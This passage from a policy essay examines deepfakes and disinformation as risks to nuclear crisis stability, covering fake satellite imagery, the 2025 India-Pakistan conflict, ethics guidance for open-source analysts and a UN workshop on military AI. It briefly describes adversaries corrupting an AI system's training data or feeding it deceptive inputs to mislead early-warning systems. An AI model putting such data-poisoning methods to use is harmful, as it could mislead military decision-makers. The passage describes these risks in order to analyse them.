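A deepfake could, however, make a false alarm harder to recognise. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He judged the alarm by its context, so he would have had less reason to doubt it if a convincing video of an American president declaring war had been circulating that night.

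Dumbacher also fears that AI used in early warning could report an attack by mistake. She wants to keep AI out of these systems because no country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train the software partly on invented data. Trinkunas and Lin share this concern about training data and add that armed forces have an incentive to corrupt the data that an adversary's AI depends on. These are serious problems, but an AI system can misread radar data without any deepfake, and labelling synthetic videos would not prevent that error.

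Satellite images are a harder case, because people regard them as unusually reliable. On 30 July 2026 Google Earth introduced a feature that let anyone zoom in on a place and type a description of what should appear there. Within hours researchers had used it to make bomb craters, fires and nuclear power plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes using it to place an invented Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google said that each picture carried an invisible watermark and that it blocked harmful topics. The federation replies that researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim and that a casual viewer would not check for one anyway. Google withdrew the feature the next day, saying this was temporary while it built stronger safeguards.

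The federation expects such images to cause panic, confusion and sudden shifts in public opinion, but does not think they are likely to start wars or influence targeting on their own. Military intelligence services with their own satellites can compare a suspicious picture with a fresh one. Nuclear-armed states with few satellites have less protection and may depend more on commercial images.

False footage is also harder for leaders to check when it shows damage on the enemy's side. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* (2026) describes false footage that spread after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, including footage of the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* supposedly sinking. The US Navy knew its ship was afloat, but Iranian leaders had a harder time checking and might have overestimated their success if they believed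 the footage.

*Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) introduces the *Bulletin* issue that carried Lin's article. Drollette argues that recent history makes Lin's scenarios plausible, citing Russia's claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to explode a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In the same issue, Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a nuclear weapon himself. At the time, Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson.

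Some of the evidence Russia published was much cruder than a deepfake. Slovenia's government recognised one photograph as an old picture from its own radioactive waste agency. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no sign of such a bomb. But Trinkunas and Lin recall that the Biden administration was seriously concerned that autumn that Russia might use a nuclear weapon. Western leaders could find the accusation alarming without believing in the Ukrainian bomb, because they had to ask why Russia was making it, so a better forgery would have added little to the threat.

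### Doubt about genuine evidence

Once people know that any recording could be fake, a government can dismiss a real one as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". The Federation of American Scientists imagines a government that has bombed a school by mistake and publishes a competing satellite image in which the school is still standing. Viewers who cannot tell which picture is real may believe the one they prefer.

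This weakens one of the hopes of the 2017 roundtable, that outsiders with cameras and satellite pictures would make it harder for leaders to hide preparations for an attack. The federation points out that a government could ask a mapping company under its influence to paint over a new missile silo realistically, which might not attract attention the way blurring does. The alteration would not fool a foreign intelligence service, but it could mislead the independent analysts the public relies on. Governments can also withhold the evidence. In spring 2026 the satellite company Planet stopped releasing images of the Middle East at the Trump administration's request.

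Doubt about reassurances could matter more when leaders are deciding how to respond. A president might truthfully say on video that a missile launch was a test, and the adversary might suspect a forgery or a trick. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr had already warned that states which routinely lie are not believed in a crisis. Deepfakes can give leaders another reason for distrust even if nobody makes one during the crisis.

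Private channels between governments are the obvious remedy, since they let a leader confirm who is speaking. Dumbacher recommends improving them and says that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing, although the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. A line is not enough if the other side does not answer, and China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

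Her other proposals resemble those in the 2020 book. She suggests requiring presidents to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to wait while intelligence officers validate the information behind the decision. She also wants intelligence agencies to tell policymakers consistently when AI has produced or altered material, as the US agency that analyses satellite images already does.

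### The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. The two nuclear-armed states attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

The best-documented deepfake of the conflict showed Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Its maker had altered footage of a 2024 press conference. Bellingcat found that the clip had drawn about 700,000 views on X and that several Indian news outlets had reported the admission as real.

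The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, describes a more dangerous recording, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. It says the audio circulated after Indian strikes on 10 May, alongside fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. It also says the clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them, though that is hard for anyone outside those services to know.

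The audio would have fitted the real news, because Pakistan's military had said that morning that the prime minister was calling a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had answered an invented Israeli threat in 2016, then said that no such meeting had taken place or was planned. These contradictory statements were genuine, and they probably did more than any synthetic clip to make foreign governments uncertain about Pakistan's intentions.

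Journalists, many members of the public and at least one senior official believed some of the fakes. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the undisputed king of the skies. *Dawn* pointed out that the British newspaper had never printed this and that the front page circulating online was a forgery. The story flattered Dar's own side, so it is closer to blowback than to deception by an enemy, and it came too late to affect the fighting.

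No public evidence shows that a fake changed any official decision in the conflict. India was responding to a real massacre, and Pakistan to real strikes on its air bases. The two sides' heads of military operations agreed the ceasefire by telephone, over a line that a social media video could not imitate. However, both governments' deliberations remain secret, and the fighting lasted only four days, which left little time for any slow influence to take effect.

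The effect on the public may have been larger. Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and viewers who believed in a sweeping victory had reason to resent a ceasefire. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, received so much abuse after announcing the ceasefire that he made his X account private. Nobody has shown that false reports caused the abuse, but the episode resembles the trap Greenhill described, in which leaders find it harder to back down because the public believes a rumour.

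## The two workshops of 2019: open-source analysts and military AI

Outside governments, independent open-source analysts do much of the work of checking images and claims that circulate during a crisis. In July 2019 the Stanley Center brought a group of them to Boulder, Colorado, to discuss how they decide what to publish. The following month it helped run a workshop on the military uses of AI at the United Nations in New York. Neither meeting was mainly about disinformation.

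### Why independent analysts matter in a crisis

Participants in the 2017 roundtable had hoped that outsiders with satellite images would make it harder for governments to lie. Such analysts can work fast. In spring 2021, after public hints that China was expanding its intercontinental missile force, a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California found a new missile field. The *Washington Post* published the team's maps within three months, as the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2021) recounts, and analysts elsewhere soon mapped two more fields.

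But an accurate finding can still make a crisis worse. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in revenge for the killing of its general Qassem Soleimani, and the Trump administration played down the damage. One analyst saw from satellite images that the missiles seemed to have hit their targets, but hesitated to post this, fearing it might encourage the president to retaliate. The administration's account was misleading, since the Pentagon later diagnosed more than 100 soldiers with brain injuries, but it probably made it easier for both governments to stop. The analyst told this story in an interview for the Center, which partly fictionalised some accounts to hide the speakers' identities, so the details may not be exact.

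In February 2019 India said it had destroyed a terrorist camp in Pakistan. An analyst found satellite evidence that the strike had missed, and had to consider whether publishing it would add to the pressure for war. According to the Stanley Center's *Talking with Journalists and Analysts about the Ethics of Open Source*, the analyst chose not to publish. Other organisations published similar images within about a week, so the analyst's decision made little difference to what the public learned.

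Analysts can also be wrong, or reveal too much. *The Gray Spectrum*, the Stanley Center's readout of the Boulder workshop, repeats a list of dangers that an office of the US Congress drew up in 1987, when satellite pictures were new to journalism. A news organisation might give away a military operation, provoke a government by exposing something sensitive, or publish facts that left leaders less room to handle a crisis. It might also start a needless crisis by misreading an image.

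After an explosion at an Iranian nuclear facility, analysts used satellite data to confirm the location. A reporter then added that Iran had detained an international inspector the year before and claimed to have found traces of nitrates on the inspector's hands. One of the Center's interviewees complained that every fact in the story was correct, yet readers could conclude that an inspector had planted a bomb.

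### Hanham's warhead photographs

In 2017, according to *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (Hanham and Shin, 2020), North Korea released photographs of a round silver device that it presented as a nuclear warhead. (State media had published pictures matching this description in March 2016, so the year may be wrong.) Melissa Hanham, a specialist in North Korea's weapons, wanted to know whether the device was credible and small enough to fit on a missile. By her account, she estimated its size from Kim Jong Un's height, the missile in the background and pictures of the room from several angles, and studied each wire, hexagon and pentagon on its surface. She worried that she had learned too much, and decided not to publish her measurements or her comparison with pictures of other warheads.

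She had two reasons to hold back. The details might help someone design a weapon, and a finding that the device looked real would lend credibility to propaganda that threatened the region. But the public had an interest in understanding how dangerous North Korea had become.

The worry about weapon design seems the weaker of her reasons. North Korea already knew the size of its own device, and building a working bomb takes far more than a sphere's outer dimensions, though another state might have learned something from an expert comparison of several warheads. The propaganda problem is harder. A favourable assessment would have helped North Korea bluff if the device was a model, but if it was real, silence left people underestimating a threat, and a government that doubts an adversary's real deterrent may take greater risks. The photographs showed only the outside, so they could not establish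 whether the device was real. Withholding the analysis was defensible, but foreign intelligence services could make the same measurements, so it mainly affected the public debate. Hanham and her co-author, Jaewoo Shin, wrote in 2020 that they were still grappling with the case.

### The Boulder workshop and its recommendations

Hanham became deputy director of the Open Nuclear Network, which held the workshop with the Center on 18 and 19 July 2019. The network is a programme of the One Earth Future Foundation and uses open sources to reduce the risk that error or deception leads to nuclear war. Analysts, experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, journalists and representatives of satellite companies met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what. A media ethics specialist from Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics led the discussion. The field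 had few analysts from Asia, Africa or South America, which Hanham and Shin call the project's first "red flag".

Most participants said they regularly thought about ethics, but when the organisers asked them to rate the available guidance, most said they knew of none. The readout gives the example of an analyst who obtained a satellite image of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant two days after the tsunami of March 2011. The image showed far worse damage than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person who had it, and she had four hours to decide what to do. Publishing it could help residents protect themselves, but it could also spread panic and get in the way of rescue workers. She sent the image privately to contacts in several governments and other organisations.

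The participants wanted training, teaching materials and a code of ethics. They also suggested a network of peers who would review one another's work before publication, with an ombudsman to investigate complaints and a team to rebut bad analysis and disinformation. Funders could favour applicants who employed trained analysts. The organisers acknowledged that reviews take time when everyone is in a hurry to publish, and that there is little evidence that codes of conduct improve behaviour. The Open Nuclear Network promised to make following its own code a condition of employment.

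Most independent analysts have no such employer. In *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, a paper for the Center, Ashdown (2022) contrasts them with government intelligence officers, who work in secret but under defined lines of accountability. Independent analysts work in the open, but it is unclear to whom they answer, and they lose almost all control over a finding once they publish it. Ashdown also reports that participants in the Center's discussions thought any central authority would be quite difficult to create. A code may therefore help conscientious analysts, but it will do little to restrain a careless amateur or a hoaxer, who may do more harm in a crisis.

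### Interviews, a workbook and teaching

In June and July 2020 the Center and the Ethical Journalism Network, which promotes standards in journalism, interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists for about 45 minutes each. They published the results in January 2022 as *Feeling the Burden*. Most of the analysts used no ethical framework. Their organisations usually reviewed work for accuracy and legal risk before publication but seldom for ethics. When the interviewers asked about ethics, some analysts described how carefully they checked their facts, although publishing a correct finding can still do harm.

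Analysts who passed findings to a client or journalist often assumed that the recipient would consider the consequences, so it was easy for no one to do so. They also worked under time pressure, since reporters might want a comment within minutes of an image appearing. Some hurried because they feared that a less careful person would publish first. If many analysts reason this way, even those who would prefer to wait will hurry.

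The Stanley Center recommended teaching analysts the ethics of journalism and asking grant applicants how they would handle ethical problems. It also wanted intelligence agencies to provide trusted contacts who could warn analysts when a publication might expose a secret method. These contacts would prevent some accidental disclosures but could also give officials a way to suppress inconvenient findings. One analyst described in an interview how they had discovered an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities and consulted officials, who wanted them to wait. The analyst guessed that negotiations were under way but published anyway, and international inspectors still got access to the site.

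Hanham interviewed 25 analysts for a workbook that the Center published in 2022. Hanham, in *Setting Your Moral Compass*, adapts a method from the Markkula Center with five steps:

1. Identify the dilemma, and make sure it is not just a question of law or cost.
2. Get the facts, including who could help.
3. Weigh the options by their consequences and by what they mean for rights, justice, the common good, one's own character and care for the people affected.
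4. Test the decision on a trusted colleague, or imagine announcing it on television.
5. Act, then learn from the result.

One of the exercises closely follows the North Korean crisis of 2017. Two students, Olivia and Jungho, see dark objects on an airstrip near Pyongyang while the American president is rumoured to be considering a pre-emptive strike. The objects may be preparations for a missile launch or shipping containers. The image is so coarse that a measurement could be off by 1.4 metres, and other groups will probably report the same thing within hours. Hanham prompts the students to consider who might be harmed even if they are right, and to consult their professor. They could wait for another image, publish only part of what they know, work with an experienced journalist or share the finding with a few people.

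The method gives analysts more options than publishing or staying silent, and it makes a hurried analyst pause. Hanham stresses that it does not produce a correct answer. Two people could follow the steps honestly and reach opposite decisions. The Center does not appear to have published any evidence on whether the method changes what analysts do.

Others have taken up the work to some extent. Laderman, Xu and colleagues proposed a code of ethics for independent groups and for the organisations that verify treaties in *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (2022). Loehrke, who co-chaired the 2017 roundtable, was a co-author. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) cites *The Gray Spectrum* as an example of guidance for the field, alongside a protocol on human rights investigations from the University of California, Berkeley.

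The Center also helps train new nuclear analysts. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held its first week-long "bootcamp" for them in Washington, with more than two dozen participants from across the United States. Stanley Center staff introduced ethical frameworks on the first day, according to FAS's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts, one satellite image at a time*. FAS held the second bootcamp in Montreal in 2026, in partnership with the Center. FAS's *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp* (2026) describes a programme that again included ethics and drew participants from many more countries, including China, Indonesia and Kenya. FAS plans a third bootcamp for summer 2027. New analysts also need to learn how to recognise AI-generated satellite images, now that anyone can make a convincing one.

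### The United Nations workshop on military AI

The August 2019 workshop took place over two days at the UN's New York headquarters. The Center organised it with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Swiss government paid for it. Diplomats met researchers and people from technology companies. The organisers particularly wanted the companies there because private firms develop most AI. The report, published in June 2020, does not list the participants. It consists of a summary by Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center, three discussion papers from the United States, China and Russia, and the political scientist Jennifer Spindel's introduction to the papers (UNODA, Stanley Center and Stimson Center's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*).

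Sisson reports that the participants expected real benefits from AI. It could spare soldiers dull or dangerous work, lower the cost of logistics, and improve surveillance in ways that help commanders avoid harming civilians. It might also help peacekeeping through clearer communication of what armed forces can do and intend to do.

The participants also saw risks beyond autonomous weapons. As systems grow more complex, people may trust them without understanding them, and then fail to notice errors. An officer who relies on a machine's advice may dismiss information that contradicts it, and the machine's speed may discourage deliberation. Competition between states could lead them to deploy poorly tested systems and conceal their progress, which would make rivals more suspicious.

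The participants agreed mainly that no single measure would be enough to govern military AI. Some doubted that existing international law covered every military use of it. They suggested shared testing protocols, common definitions, seats for companies on the committees that review new weapons, and more openness between governments. The proposals are sensible but general, partly because nobody knew how armed forces would use the technology.

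### The American, Chinese and Russian papers

In the American paper, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity. He sees nothing inherently alarming in armed forces using AI, but thinks particular uses could be dangerous. An army cannot test a system under real wartime conditions until a war begins, so software that works in training may fail in combat. Having a person supervise may not help. In 2003 people were overseeing the automated Patriot air defence system when it shot down two friendly aircraft.

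Even a system that works perfectly may carry out a decision that leaders no longer want. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviet Union shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but changed their minds when it happened. A machine programmed to retaliate would have attacked. Scharre also fears that competing military systems could escalate a clash before anyone intervened, much as trading software has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no comparable authority exists to stop the fighting in a war.

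The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association signed the Chinese paper, which Spindel attributes to Wu Jinhuai. The paper is more optimistic about what AI can do in war. Wu expects AI to predict the outcome of conflicts more accurately and cites a simulated air battle in 2016 in which software beat a human pilot. Wu insists that people should make the final decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that when weapons become fast enough, fighting between autonomous systems "might be the only way out".

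Both papers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that states cannot ban outright. Scharre thinks agreements on specific uses might succeed, but he counts mostly on armed forces to test their own systems, because commanders don't want unreliable weapons. Wu thinks an agreement to control algorithms is unlikely while relations between the major powers are poor, and instead sets out legal questions for governments to discuss. One is how to tell whether an attack is imminent, which is also where false information could do the most damage.

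Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, writes most about nuclear weapons. He fears that fleets of unmanned vessels could find submarines that now survive by hiding, and that AI could guide precise strikes on an adversary's command centres. A state that expected such a strike might use its weapons first, or build exotic ones in response, as Russia has done with a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He proposes that states tell one another about their unmanned weapons, as European countries already did for some conventional arms. He also warns that governments may hand threat assessment to machines without deciding to, through a series of technical upgrades.

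Some of the technical claims are out of date. Scharre wrote that AI systems could perform only the specific tasks they were built for, which is not true of the general-purpose models now in wide use. His points about scarce wartime data and excessive trust in machines do not depend on that limitation.

### Nuclear weapons and manipulated information

Spindel writes that the three authors agree that AI probably should not make launch decisions and that it shows promise in early warning. Their papers offer little support for this. The Chinese paper mentions nuclear weapons only in passing and discusses neither question. Scharre says that accurate warning of a surprise attack would be stabilising but, like Dumbacher, doubts that such rare events can supply enough training data. He cites Operation RYAN, the Soviet search for signs of an American attack, as an example of a government collecting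 indicators without knowing what they meant.

Spindel's own argument is more useful. AI might give leaders longer to think by processing warning data faster, but it could also shorten a crisis if governments let machines act on what they detected.

The report discusses how machines can be deceived, but not deepfakes or disinformation aimed at leaders. Scharre explains that an adversary can corrupt the data an AI system learns from, or feed it inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. Workshop participants debated whether anyone could use AI to distort nuclear command and control, including early warning, but Sisson records no conclusion.

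Kozyulin nearly connects this with false news. He describes a Russian defence centre, opened in 2014, that automatically monitors open sources, forecasts world events and prepares recommendations for the armed forces. He warns that using AI to assess a crisis would increase the risk of unintended war, but does not consider what would happen if the open sources were full of fabrications. Such a system could pass a false story to commanders as analysis, without the caveats a careful human analyst might have added.

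### The governance of AI in nuclear systems by 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command and control, including any part that uses AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions are not legally binding, and the United States and Russia opposed this one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Human control also would not stop false information from reaching the person making the decision. On 4 December 2026, 75 countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons used a UN conference to call on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons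 under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).
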